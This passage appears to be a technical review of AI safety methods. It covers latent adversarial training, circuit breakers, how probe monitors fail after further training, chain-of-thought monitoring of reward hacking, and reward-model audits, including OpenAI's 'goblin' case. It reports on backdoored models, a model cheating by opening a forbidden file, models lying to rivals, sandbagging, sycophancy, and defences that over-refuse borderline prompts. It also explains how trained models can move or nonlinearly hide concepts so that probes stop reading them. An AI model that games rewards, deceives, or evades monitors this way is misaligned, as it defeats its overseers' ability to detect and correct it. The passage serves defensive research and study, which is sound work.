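Latent adversarial training (LAT) leaves the activations of harmful text where they are and tries to make the model behave well even when something disturbs them. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the network at a chosen layer. Let *f* be the part that turns a prompt *x* into activations and *g* the part that turns activations into an output. With *y* as the desired output and *L* as the loss, the objective is

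min over θ of Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of *L*( *g*( *f*(*x*ᵢ) + δᵢ ), *y*ᵢ )

where θ stands for the model's weights. The maximum is the adversary's part: for each example, it looks for the perturbation δ, no longer than ε, that does the most damage. The minimum is ordinary training, carried out with that perturbation in place.

This version is untargeted, because the adversary pushes the model away from the right answer without aiming at any particular wrong one. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the adversary a target. Each of their training examples for jailbreaks has a harmful request, a refusal *y* and a harmful answer *ỹ*. The adversary now solves

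δᵢ = argmin over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *L*( *g*( *f*(*x*ᵢ) + δ ), *ỹ*ᵢ )

In the inner step, the weights stay fixed. The training program runs the model on the request with a perturbation δ added, measures how unlikely the harmful answer is, and computes how each number in δ affects that. It adjusts δ to make the harmful answer more likely, shortens δ if it has grown longer than ε, and repeats this several times. In the outer step, the program keeps δ fixed and changes the weights to make the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely despite the perturbation. It then discards δ and moves on to new examples. After training, the model runs without perturbations. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four layers at once, and only at the tokens of the request.

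A toy model shows the effect of one round. Suppose the model refuses with probability σ(⟨*w*, *h*⟩ + *b*), with *w* = (0.6, 0.8) and *b* = 0. A harmful request gives *h* = (2, 1), so the score is 2 and the model refuses 88% of the time. If ε is 3, the worst perturbation is −3*w* = (−1.8, −2.4). It moves the activation to (0.2, −1.4) and lowers the score to −1, so the model refuses only 27% of the time. Suppose the outer step can change only *b* and raises it to 2. The model then refuses 73% of the time under the same perturbation. But a harmless request that scored −3 now scores −1, so the model refuses it 27% of the time instead of 5%.

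A real network can learn something subtler than a general tendency to refuse, but its training has to favour that. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore added ordinary conversations to the training data or, with better results, penalised the model when its predictions on such conversations differed from the original model's.

### Why this might cover unknown attacks

The argument for LAT is that very different prompts can have similar effects inside the model. There are too many possible prompts to search, but Casper and colleagues argue that the later representations are more compressed and abstract, so an adversary that changes them directly can trigger a failure without finding the prompt that causes it.

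If training keeps the loss on a request *x* below some value *c* for every perturbation up to length ε, then any other prompt *x*′ with ‖*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)‖ ≤ ε also has a loss below *c*, whatever its wording and whether or not anyone has thought of it.

Each part of that argument can fail in practice. The inner step finds a bad perturbation, but not necessarily the worst one. A jailbreak may move the activations further than ε, and because a long prompt has many more tokens than the plain request, the distance between the two is not well defined without some way to match them up. Many perturbations within the limit also correspond to no possible prompt. Casper and colleagues see this as an advantage because the adversary can reach states that testers would miss, but it also means that some of the training guards against dangers that cannot arise.

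Their experiments gave the idea qualified support. They planted backdoors (hidden triggers that set off a chosen response) in Llama 2 7B and then trained it on clean data. LAT removed the backdoors better than perturbing the input embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) on one dataset, but worse on the other. Under some settings, either method strengthened a backdoor. They did not test jailbreaks, and they report that results depend on the choice of layer and that there is no principled way to choose ε.

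Targeted LAT did much better against backdoors. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models that other researchers had backdoored with a secret keyword by poisoning the preference training. Their own training did not use the keyword, and its harmful examples came from a separate dataset. A reward model then scored the models' answers to prompts containing the keyword. In one case, the average score was −12.9 before training, −8.7 after direct preference optimisation on clean data, and +2.7 when they added LAT.

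They also tested jailbreaks. Across plain requests and five attacks, the average success rate on Llama 3 8B was 19.6% for the original model, 6.0% after refusal training, and 1.8% after training that included LAT and perturbations of the input embeddings. The score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. They did not train Llama 3 with the embedding perturbations alone, so the figures do not isolate LAT's contribution. On Llama 2, the full combination was the most robust on average and needed over 700 times fewer passes through the model than the adversarial training that Zou and colleagues used for comparison.

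An experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues suggests that LAT does not fully remove the mechanisms behind harmful behaviour. They had hoped it would, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, which merely suppresses the behaviour. They made a model unlearn hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security, then trained it repeatedly on just two of the forgotten examples. The model regained an average of 74.7% of the lost performance without LAT and 59.9% with it, so most of the knowledge was still easy to recover.

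### What LAT does to refusal

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (April 2025), Abbas, Petrova and colleagues examined how LAT changes a model's internal states. They compared Llama-2-7B-chat with two versions of it that had been trained further, one with untargeted LAT at the fourth layer and the other with perturbations of the input embeddings. They took the difference in activations between the harmful and harmless instruction in each of 100 pairs, then measured how much of the variation in these differences lay along a few directions.

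LAT concentrated refusal in fewer directions, though the researchers had expected it to spread refusal over more. The first two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the LAT model, compared with 54% in the original and 49% in the embedding-trained version. Most of the change was in the second direction, whose share rose from about 5% to 20%.

Refusal that depends on few directions could be easier to disable. Abbas and colleagues removed each model's own main refusal direction from its activations and sent it 520 harmful requests. The model trained with embedding perturbations still refused 38.1% of them, the original model 20.4% and the LAT model 16.9%. The confidence intervals of the last two overlap, so LAT may have made no difference, but it clearly did worse than embedding perturbations. Removing the LAT model's direction also reduced refusals the most in all three models.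 The LAT model seemed slightly more robust to removing the other models' directions, though the researchers do not consider this definitive.

This result comes from one small model and one kind of test. The test requires access to the weights, so the result matters most for developers who intend to release them. The result is mixed for the representation account, because LAT did change the internal state that protects the model but may have made that state easier to find.

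### The price in refusals

Zou and colleagues measured refusals on 500 requests from real users, few of which would have come near the line between harmful and harmless. In May 2026, Chen, Wang and colleagues retested both methods in *Steering Beyond the Support*, using borderline prompts, which sound dangerous but are safe to answer. The harm score in the table is an automated grader's average over six attacks, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last row shows their own method.

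| Defence | Llama 3 8B: harm | borderline refusals | Mistral 7B: harm | borderline refusals | Qwen 2.5 7B: harm | borderline refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.93 | 7.4% | 59.72 | 1.7% | 33.27 | 4.6% |
| Circuit breakers | 3.85 | 49.0% | 5.42 | 83.3% | 5.70 | 35.5% |
| LAT | 5.05 | 38.4% | 6.70 | 32.3% | 5.82 | 28.3% |
| Steering field | 4.01 | 16.6% | 5.26 | 20.7% | 4.46 | 23.3% |

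The robustness held up well against these attacks, but the refusal rates look far worse than they did in 2024. The two refusal results are compatible because they come from different prompts. If 1% of a service's harmless traffic were borderline, the rise in Mistral's refusal rate from 1.7% to 83.3% would add refusals for about 0.8% of all harmless traffic. That is tolerable for some products, but it is 16 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's probe and classifier flagged in production. The model might be useless for a service for doctors or security researchers, which would get far more borderline requests. Scores on knowledge and reasoning tests mostly fell by a few points or less, so a developer who checked only those would miss the problem.

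The new method's advantage is probably smaller than it looks, since Chen and colleagues trained it on 500 prompts from the same collection they used to measure borderline refusals. Results for the older methods also vary a lot between studies. In May, Mistral trained with LAT refused 32.3% of borderline prompts and had a harm score of 8.27 on one of the attacks. When largely the same group tested LAT on the same model again in October, it refused 4.67% and had a harm score of 19.27 on that attack. The second training run seems to have balanced safety and helpfulness differently, which fits the warning by Casper and colleagues that LAT is sensitive to its settings. Developers should therefore treat any single figure for LAT as the result of one of many possible trade-offs between safety and helpfulness.

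### Adversaries that are too alike

*Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) identifies a weakness in how LAT chooses its perturbations. The adversary in targeted LAT aims at a fixed harmful answer, so it keeps making the model comply in much the same way. Real jailbreaks also lead models to answer in character, in code or in another language. On an attack that uses code, targeted LAT reduced Llama 3's harm score only from 22.34 to 19.24, while it cut the score by roughly half or more on the other attacks.

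Their alternative has no target answer. The adversary learns 64 directions at an early layer and measures the average shift *c*ₖ each one causes at a later layer. It then maximises the nuclear norm of the matrix *C* = [*c*₁, …, *c*₆₄], which is the sum of its singular values. This rewards shifts that are large and different from one another. Two identical shifts of length 1 have a nuclear norm of √2, or about 1.41, while two perpendicular ones have a nuclear norm of 2. The outer step trains the model to refuse under all the directions and to answer harmless requests as before.

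With this training, Llama 3's score on the code attack fell to 8.32, and the other two models improved by similar amounts. To test whether variety was responsible, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen with one targeted direction, with the 64 least similar directions out of 512, and with all 512. The 64 worked as well as the 512, and both worked better than the single direction. They conclude that the variety of directions matters more than the number. A run with 64 similar directions would have tested this more directly, but they do not report one.

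The method from May similarly tries to simulate a wide range of jailbroken states, but it does not change the model's weights. It starts from the activations of plain harmful requests that the model refuses and adds directions that turn the refusal into compliance. A small separate network is trained to push such states back towards refusal and leave harmless ones alone, and it acts on the activations while the model runs. During training, some of the simulated states came to resemble those that real jailbreaks cause, and robustness improved at the same time. Chen and colleagues present the resemblance as a helpful indicator, not as proof of the cause. When an attacker optimised against the defended Mistral model, the harm score for one attack rose from 7.10 to 15.54, still far below the undefended model's 63.34.

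Both methods add straight-line perturbations to their starting states. In October, Chen and colleagues conceded that real jailbreaks probably form a more complicated shape that these perturbations cannot fully cover.

### Harm that nobody labelled

Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training (LAT) depend on the representation account more than probes do. Circuit breakers work only if different routes to the same harm pass through the same internal states, harmless text mostly avoids those states, and the training examples produce them. LAT relies on a similar assumption, that the states behind a future failure are close to the ones the adversary finds.

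Coverage is the easiest condition for a developer to check. Zou and colleagues divided their harmful examples into six categories, trained a model on each and tested it on all six. Each model was strongly protected in the category it was trained on, and its protection in the others depended largely on how similar they were to that category. Training on examples of illegal activity in general protected more broadly than training on examples of cybercrime. Limited coverage is manageable for well-known dangers, because a developer can list them and generate text for each.

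The origin of the harm matters less than one might expect. Targeted LAT removed most of the backdoored models' harmful behaviour, even though they had learned it from poisoned preference data, which makes it a clear case for the training-signal account. LAT worked because Sheshadri and colleagues knew roughly what the bad responses would look like and had a dataset of similar text with the right labels.

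Flattery encouraged by a reward model has not been labelled as harmful, so it would not be in the circuit breaker set. It could easily be in the retain set, which contains ordinary conversations. The retain loss penalises differences from the original model, so it is lowest when the new model processes those conversations exactly as before, including any flattery. The penalty that Sheshadri and colleagues use to preserve ordinary behaviour has the same effect. Untargeted LAT needs examples of desired outputs but not harmful ones. If the desired outputs came from the flattering model or its preference data, LAT would train the model to flatter more reliably.

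Zou and colleagues suggest that a developer could extend circuit breakers to dishonesty or power-seeking just by changing the examples. To extend them to flattery, a developer would first have to notice the flattery and collect clear cases. Rerouting would then work only if the model represents flattery differently from sincere praise; otherwise the training would damage both. A developer who has collected these cases also knows enough to look for the reward model error that produced them.

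## How further training changes what a probe can read

A probe is a fixed direction and offset, fitted to the activations of one version of a model. Any later training changes the weights that produce those activations, whether the developer is installing a circuit breaker or updating the model on new data. The probe still returns a score for every request, but the score may no longer measure what the probe was fitted to detect.

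Fel and colleagues at the company Goodfire studied a hard version of this problem, in which the developer also uses the probe to train the model.

### Why a developer would train against a probe

Training can underspecify a network's internal features. It changes them only in directions that lower the loss, so if two features lower it equally well, nothing in training favours the one the developer intended.

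Fel and colleagues used 2,066 pictures of birds in which every land bird appeared on land and every waterbird on water. A classifier can label all of them correctly using either the bird or the background. After ordinary training, an image model called DINOv2 scored 51.6% on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. Every label in the dataset was correct, so an auditor who checked them one by one would have found no errors, but one who counted the combinations would have noticed that two of the four were missing.

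Their remedy is to add the missing instruction as a penalty:

*L*(θ) = *R*(θ) + λ · ω(θ)

Here *R* is the ordinary training loss, ω measures how badly the model breaks a rule about some concept, and λ sets the weight on ω. The rule can forbid the model to express a concept, such as harmful content, or to rely on one. For instance, a model that screens job applications may represent an applicant's gender, but changing the gender should not change its verdict. Penalties for relying on the background raised the bird classifier's worst score to between 93% and 97.7%.

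This kind of penalty makes the probe part of the training signal. Earlier studies found that models trained against a monitor can learn to evade it, so Fel and colleagues also measured what probes could read after training.

### Where the concept goes

One possibility is that the concept moves to another direction. When the penalty stayed on the original background direction, the bird classifier began to encode the background along a different one. A small linear model shows why. Suppose the developer removes an unwanted feature *u* from a layer by deleting the directions that carry it. Let *a* be the vector with which the earlier layer writes *u* into the activations, *q* the part of the output layer that survives the deletion, and *e* the prediction error. As training continues, *a* changes at the rate

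d*a*/d*t* = −*q* · E(*e* · *u*)

The right-hand side does not contain *a*, so even after a perfect deletion the model starts to rebuild the feature at once, and it continues for as long as *u* would help reduce the error. Fel and colleagues therefore recomputed the background direction during training and moved the penalty to it, usually every 100 steps.

The layer can also stop encoding the concept altogether. Some of the penalties fall as the activations encode less of the concept. Under one of them, the last layer's activations for land and water pictures of each kind of bird merged, and even a new nonlinear probe could no longer tell the backgrounds apart. This is the least worrying outcome at the last layer, because the output can't use the concept either.

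The third way a feature can escape a probe is through a nonlinear code. Suppose an activation has two numbers, *c* and *c* · *u*, where *c* is an ordinary feature and both *c* and *u* are either 1 or −1. When *u* is 1, the activation is (1, 1) or (−1, −1). When *u* is −1, it is (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0) and no straight line separates them, so a linear probe can't read *u*, but multiplying the two numbers recovers it exactly.

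Fel and colleagues found a similar result in the bird classifier when they applied LEACE, which erases a concept by making the groups' average activations equal. At the layer where they applied it, the original direction had an AUROC of 0.44 and a refitted linear probe had 0.59, but a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could read the background again.

Recomputing the deleted direction too often may encourage nonlinear codes. In a small simulated network, the unwanted feature came back in linear form when the researchers recomputed the direction every 20 or more steps. When they recomputed it every 10 or fewer steps, linear probes found almost nothing, but the network still used the feature and a nonlinear probe read it almost perfectly. This was a single run of a toy model, but it suggests that a developer who repeatedly uses linear probes to find and remove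 a concept could make the network encode it in a form those probes can't detect.

### Five levels of monitoring

Whether a concept is still monitorable depends on how much of the original monitor the developer is willing to replace. Fel and colleagues define five levels:

| Level | Monitor | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original linear probe, unchanged | The original probe still works |
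| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer | The concept is still linearly readable there |
| 3 | A new nonlinear probe at the same layer | The layer still holds the concept, perhaps in a nonlinear code |
| 4 | A new probe at another layer | The concept is readable elsewhere in the model |
| 5 | A different model that reads the input or output | The concept is visible in the text, whatever the trained model represents |

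If level 1 fails and level 2 succeeds, the concept has probably moved. If level 2 also fails and level 3 succeeds, its encoding has become nonlinear. Fel and colleagues do not claim that the three escapes are the only ones. A model might also spread a concept over several layers or token positions, which would require other monitors.

### A direction can rotate without ruining the probe

Suppose activations have two numbers. Harmless texts scatter around (0, 0) and harmful ones around (4, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in each number. The probe reads only the first number and flags anything above 2. It catches 97.7% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless ones. Now let further training move the harmful texts while the harmless ones stay put:

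| New centre of harmful texts | Rotation | Harmful texts caught | AUROC, original probe | AUROC, refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 0° | 97.7% | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| (4, 6.93) | 60° | 97.7% | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| (2, 3.46) | 60° | 50% | 0.921 | 0.998 |
| (0, 4) | 90° | 2.3% | 0.500 | 0.998 |
| (−2, 3.46) | 120° | about 0% | 0.079 | 0.998 |

The same 60° rotation leaves the probe's detection rate intact in one case and halves it in the other. The detection rate depends on how far apart the groups are along the probe's direction, relative to their scatter along that direction. The false-alarm rate is 2.3% in every row, so a developer who checked only false alarms would miss the drop in detection.

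In the harmfulness experiments, the angle of rotation alone would not have predicted how differently two kinds of training affected the original probe. One rotated Mistral's harmfulness direction by about 50° and left the probe with an AUROC of 0.84. The other rotated it by up to 62° and largely disabled the probe.

### Two ways to lower the same penalty

Whether the probe survives depends more on how its score enters training. Suppose the model writes an output *y* to a prompt *x* with probability π(*y*|*x*), the probe gives the output a score *s*, and the penalty for that score is ρ(*s*). For one score per output, the gradient of the expected penalty is

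∇ω = E[ ρ(*s*) · ∇log π(*y*|*x*) ] + E[ ρ′(*s*) · ∇*s* ]

The part with log π changes which outputs the model samples. The part with ∇*s* changes the score that a fixed output receives.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer half the time and a safe one otherwise, and the probe scores the harmful answer 3 and the safe one 0. With ρ(*s*) = *s*, the expected penalty is 1.5. If training reduces the harmful answer's frequency to 20%, the penalty falls to 0.6. The penalty also falls to 0.6 if the model still gives the harmful answer half the time but training alters the activations so that this answer scores 1.2, which leaves the model as harmful as before and the probe worse at detecting the harm.

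A developer can remove the ∇*s* part by treating each score as a constant when computing the gradient, but the activations still change whenever the weights do. As a further precaution, the developer can compute the score on a frozen model that reads the generated text, since training cannot change that model's activations for a given text.

### What the original and refitted probes could still read

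Fel and colleagues tested reward hacking on a number puzzle. Qwen3.5-9B had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it could cheat by opening a file it was told not to read. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Subtracting a probe-based score from the reward nearly eliminated the cheating, and the models ended up solving 96% to 98% of the puzzles honestly.

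For harmfulness, they trained Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed, using the internal score as the only reward. In both experiments, they then ran stored texts through the trained models and applied the original probe and a refitted one.

| | Reward hacking (balanced accuracy, 150 updates) | Harmfulness (AUROC, 50 updates) |
|---|---|---|
| Original probe before training | 0.98 | 0.87 |
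| Original probe, gradient through the score | 0.57 | 0.58–0.64 |
| Original probe, no gradient through the score | 0.87–0.90 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Refitted linear probe, gradient through the score | 0.97–0.98 | 0.84–0.86 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on each class, so random guessing scores 0.5. When the gradient passed through the score, the original probes fell close to 0.5, but refitted probes recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy because the concept had moved but was still linearly readable. In a longer run on Mistral, the original probe's AUROC fell to 0.30 after 400 updates, meaning it ranked harmful answers below safe ones more often than not. Refitted probes still scored 0.83 to 0.87, and nonlinear probes improved on them by at most 0.04.

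A control experiment supports the gradient explanation. Fel and colleagues began with a penalty that affected the model only through its output probabilities, then added one that acted directly on its activations. With the second penalty, the original probe's AUROC fell by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74.

Keeping the gradient out of the score helps, but less than the table first suggests. On the number puzzle, balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to between 0.87 and 0.90, which raises the average error rate from 2% to at least 10%. Scoring on a frozen copy reduced harmful answers far more than training through the probe did, but the selected models also refused more safe prompts that merely sounded dangerous (14% to 20%, compared with 2% to 10%). With much longer training, their answers to harmful prompts turned into moralising monologues and strings of refusals, which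 the frozen copy scored as harmless. The harmfulness results come from one run per setting, while the puzzle results are averages of three runs.

Sycophancy was the mildest case. Fel and colleagues trained the open model OLMo 3 7B with direct preference optimisation on 124,942 pairs of answers. This training makes the model more likely to give up a correct answer when a user objects. A language model judged fewer than 1% of the individual answers sycophantic, and more of these were rejected answers than chosen ones. One suspected cause is that the chosen answers came from a larger model, which is more than ten times as sycophantic as the small model that wrote the rejected ones. Removing 30,000 suspicious pairs barely helped. Penalising the model for relying on the sycophancy direction kept sycophancy near its earlier level and preserved the gains on benchmarks.

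The original direction's AUROC for sycophancy fell only from 0.981 to 0.931, and a refitted linear probe stayed perfect throughout. These figures come from a single run on an easy test. The answers followed five templates, with phrases like "I apologize for the mistake" in one class and "I stand by my answer" in the other, so a probe could do well by detecting an apology.

### A refitted probe can measure the wrong thing

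Training can change how well a probe works even when the training doesn't use the probe. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) cites work by Taufeeque and colleagues in which the average AUROC on unfamiliar data fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning that never used the probe. But fifty updates of two methods that used only a text-based harm score barely changed the performance of the original harmfulness probes, which had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.87.

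A score below 0.5 invites the conclusion that the model has learned to hide the truth, or no longer represents it. Jayabahu shows that the choice of examples used to fit the probe can produce the same score. In his game, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. If the developer fits a probe only on conversations with allies, where the model is expected to comply, the true bit and the expected answer are the same in every example. The probe could be tracking either one. With a rival they are opposites, so a probe that tracks the expected answer ranks every case backwards:

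AUROC for the expected answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, probes fitted only on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth over three training runs. Probes fitted on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same held-out activations, so the information was still present.

The mixed probes had about twice as many examples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the mixture. The model may also have kept a copy of the bit from the prompt. When the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities, mixed probes could still read it, but only at deeper layers. No model that Jayabahu tested on that version lied reliably.

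In his second experiment, he gave Llama 3.1 8B each of 14 instructions to deceive rivals and fitted a new probe for each, again only on conversations with allies. The AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which made the truth look unreadable under some instructions. A single probe, fitted once under another instruction, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. For one instruction, both probes were perfect on held-out conversations with allies, but with rivals the new probe scored 0.080 and the single probe 0.986. The model's weights were the same throughout, so refitting had produced most of the apparent change. But a frozen probe isn't always better. One that Jayabahu fitted on stated bits fell to 0.282 on inferred ones, where refitted probes reached 1.000.

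In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) found a related failure after a change in the data rather than further training. A probe fitted on role-played deception had an AUROC of 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, while a probe fitted on sandbagging data reached 0.869. They had a language model describe 100 directions in the role-play activations and keep the 19 that seemed most general. A probe restricted to those 19 reached 0.662 without any sandbagging examples, which is an improvement but still well below the probe fitted on sandbagging data.

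### Refitting after each training run

A developer therefore needs to refit and revalidate every probe after each training run. Refitting takes little compute, because the developer only has to run the stored, labelled texts through the new model and repeat the regression. Comparing the old and new probes on the same held-out texts then shows whether the old one has failed. If the new one fails too, nonlinear probes or other layers are worth trying.

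Getting labeled examples is the hardest part of updating a probe after further training. Stored texts show whether a probe can still read how the new model represents the old examples, but the new model may misbehave in ways those texts don't cover. Jayabahu's results also mean that the fitting and test sets must include cases where the model does the wrong thing, and a developer who has never caught the model lying may not have any. The developer also needs to recheck the alarm threshold on new harmless cases.

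How long a probe keeps working probably also depends on the training signal. In the linear model above, the pressure to re-encode a feature is proportional to E(*e* · *u*), which measures how much the feature would reduce the remaining error. If a reward model scores flattery too highly and a penalty suppresses it, the excess reward keeps pushing the model to represent flattery in some form that the penalty misses. Correcting the reward would remove that pressure. This is a prediction for language models, since the derivation covers only a simple linear network.

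*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) directly compares correct and faulty rewards. It tests whether a monitor can detect reward hacking from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before answering. Because the monitor reads text rather than activations, the results are not direct evidence about probes.

Three open-weight models were each trained twice per task, once with a correct reward and once with a faulty one. The faulty rewards favoured answers that exceeded a stated word limit, a preference for Gemini's responses over Claude's, or code that passed some but not all of its tests. At the end of training, the models with faulty rewards hacked in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for the others. The monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks. The models mostly kept reasoning about their instructions even as their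 outputs violated them. On the word-limit task, for example, a model would reason about staying within the limit, but its output could be three times too long.

None of these rewards penalised honest reasoning, so their faults alone were enough to make the text uninformative. The faults were unusually crude, though, since two of the three rewards gave credit only to outputs that violated the task. Yan and Hewitt had a language model infer what the reward favoured from a sample of scored outputs, then included that description in the training prompts. This raised their two measures of monitorability by an average of 24 and 42 percentage points, making the hacking easier to see, but it left the faulty reward in place.

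## Auditing reward models

If a developer corrects a faulty reward before training, they don't have to catch the hacks it would have caused. Faults in a reward model often come from the preference pairs, because raters record which of two answers is better but not why.

Developers usually turn the pairs into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that raters prefer answer *y*₁ to answer *y*₂ with a probability that depends only on the difference between their scores:

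*P*(*y*₁ ≻ *y*₂ | *x*) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂))

Here σ is the same function that turns a probe's score into a probability. Training lowers the average loss, −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻)), over all pairs, where *y*⁺ is the chosen answer and *y*⁻ the rejected one. As with a probe, confident mistakes increase this loss the most. Adding 10 to every score for one prompt does not change the loss, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another score for the same prompt.

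Suppose raters slightly prefer answers that open by complimenting the question, choosing them 57.4% of the time when the answers are otherwise equally good. The best-fitting reward model then adds log(0.574 / 0.426), or about 0.3 points, to the score of an answer with the compliment.

### How a small bias grows

Reinforcement learning can turn those 0.3 points into a habit. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, start from a standard result about the training objective with the KL penalty. The policy (the model in training) that maximises it is

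π(*y*|*x*) ∝ π₀(*y*|*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / β)

Training therefore multiplies the odds of an answer with a compliment, relative to an equally good answer without one, by exp(0.3 / β). If 5% of answers opened with a compliment before training and β is 0.1, the odds grow 20-fold and the share rises to 51%. If β is 0.05, the odds grow about 400-fold and the share reaches 95.5%. Real training runs move towards this ideal solution but stop short of it.

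Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still train quite different policies. A benchmark that only checks rankings can therefore miss how strong a bias is.

### The paired-difference audit

To find a bias like this, an auditor takes pairs of answers to the same prompt that differ in one feature, scores both and subtracts. Here are five invented pairs for the compliment:

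| Prompt | Score with compliment | Score without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.6 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | +0.3 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.8 | +0.7 |
| 5 | −0.6 | −0.8 | +0.2 |

The scores run from −0.8 to 3.2, mostly because the prompts differ, and subtracting within each pair removes that variation. The average difference is +0.3, but five pairs are too few to rely on because the 95% confidence interval, −0.12 to 0.72, includes zero. Fifty pairs with the same average and spread would narrow the interval to between 0.20 and 0.40. The auditor then repeats the test on other datasets, such as coding questions or medical advice, because a reward model may reward a feature on one dataset and penalise it on another.

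In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran audits of this kind on five reward models. In one audit, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer and changed nothing else. All five models scored wrong answers higher without the hedge. When the right answer had the hedge, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%.

To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues had a language model expand correct solutions to school mathematics problems from about 171 words to 477. An older reward model scored the long versions higher. Several recent ones penalised them, sometimes enough to rank a short wrong solution above a long correct one. The developers of the recent models had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

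Pairs of texts that differ in exactly one feature are hard to make. A language model asked to delete a compliment may also tidy the prose, and the audit then measures both changes. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by rewriting twice. Suppose a compliment adds 0.3 points to the reward and being rewritten adds 0.2. Comparing an original that has the compliment with a rewrite that lacks it gives 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, which is too low. If the rewriter then puts the compliment back, comparing the two rewrites gives 0.3, because both include the extra 0.2.

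### OpenAI and the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an audit of a reward signal used in real products. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began investigating the model's verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to check those too. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Their frequency did not seem especially alarming at the time.

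Staff and users noticed a bigger increase in goblin mentions with GPT-5.4. A second analysis traced much of it to "Nerdy", a personality users could select, whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions partly explained the model's use of "goblin" and "gremlin", but the words had become more common from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training also contributed. With help from its coding agent, Codex, OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks produced during reinforcement learning, some containing either word and some containing neither. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers containing either word.

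This test was looser than the paired audit above because the answers could differ in more than their mention of goblins. An answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. Replacing the goblins with plainer images and rescoring the answers would have separated the effect of the goblins from that of the playfulness in the rest of the answer. OpenAI reports no such test and does not give the size of the score difference.

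The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet during training the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI attributes this to transfer, strengthened by a feedback loop. Rewarded answers contained the tic, so the model produced it more often. Some of the model's answers then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made the tic even more frequent. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins and a suspicious number of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

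OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. Although GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did with that personality turned off. Employees noticed as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress these mentions.

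The goblins fit the training-signal account well. No attacker was involved, and the model was in its normal state when it produced them. But the evidence is observational, because OpenAI changed the reward and the data together and gives no figures for a model trained after both changes. Audits can also come late. Users noticed the problem first, and about five months passed between the first count of goblins and the published explanation.

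### Reading the reward model's activations

An auditor can also look inside the reward model. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains two systems against each other while the reward model stays fixed. The Hacker is a language model that earns points for high scores and loses points when the Auditor recognises its answer as an exploit. The Auditor is in effect a probe on the reward model instead of the deployed model. It is a small network that reads the activations just before the reward model's final score and estimates the probability *A* that an answer is genuinely good.

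The Auditor learns what good answers look like from the ones raters preferred, which the researchers also checked against task-specific measures. Its examples of exploits come from the Hacker, but some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers may deserve their scores. To pick out the suspicious ones, Beigi and colleagues compute

*S* = (1 − *C*) · *G*

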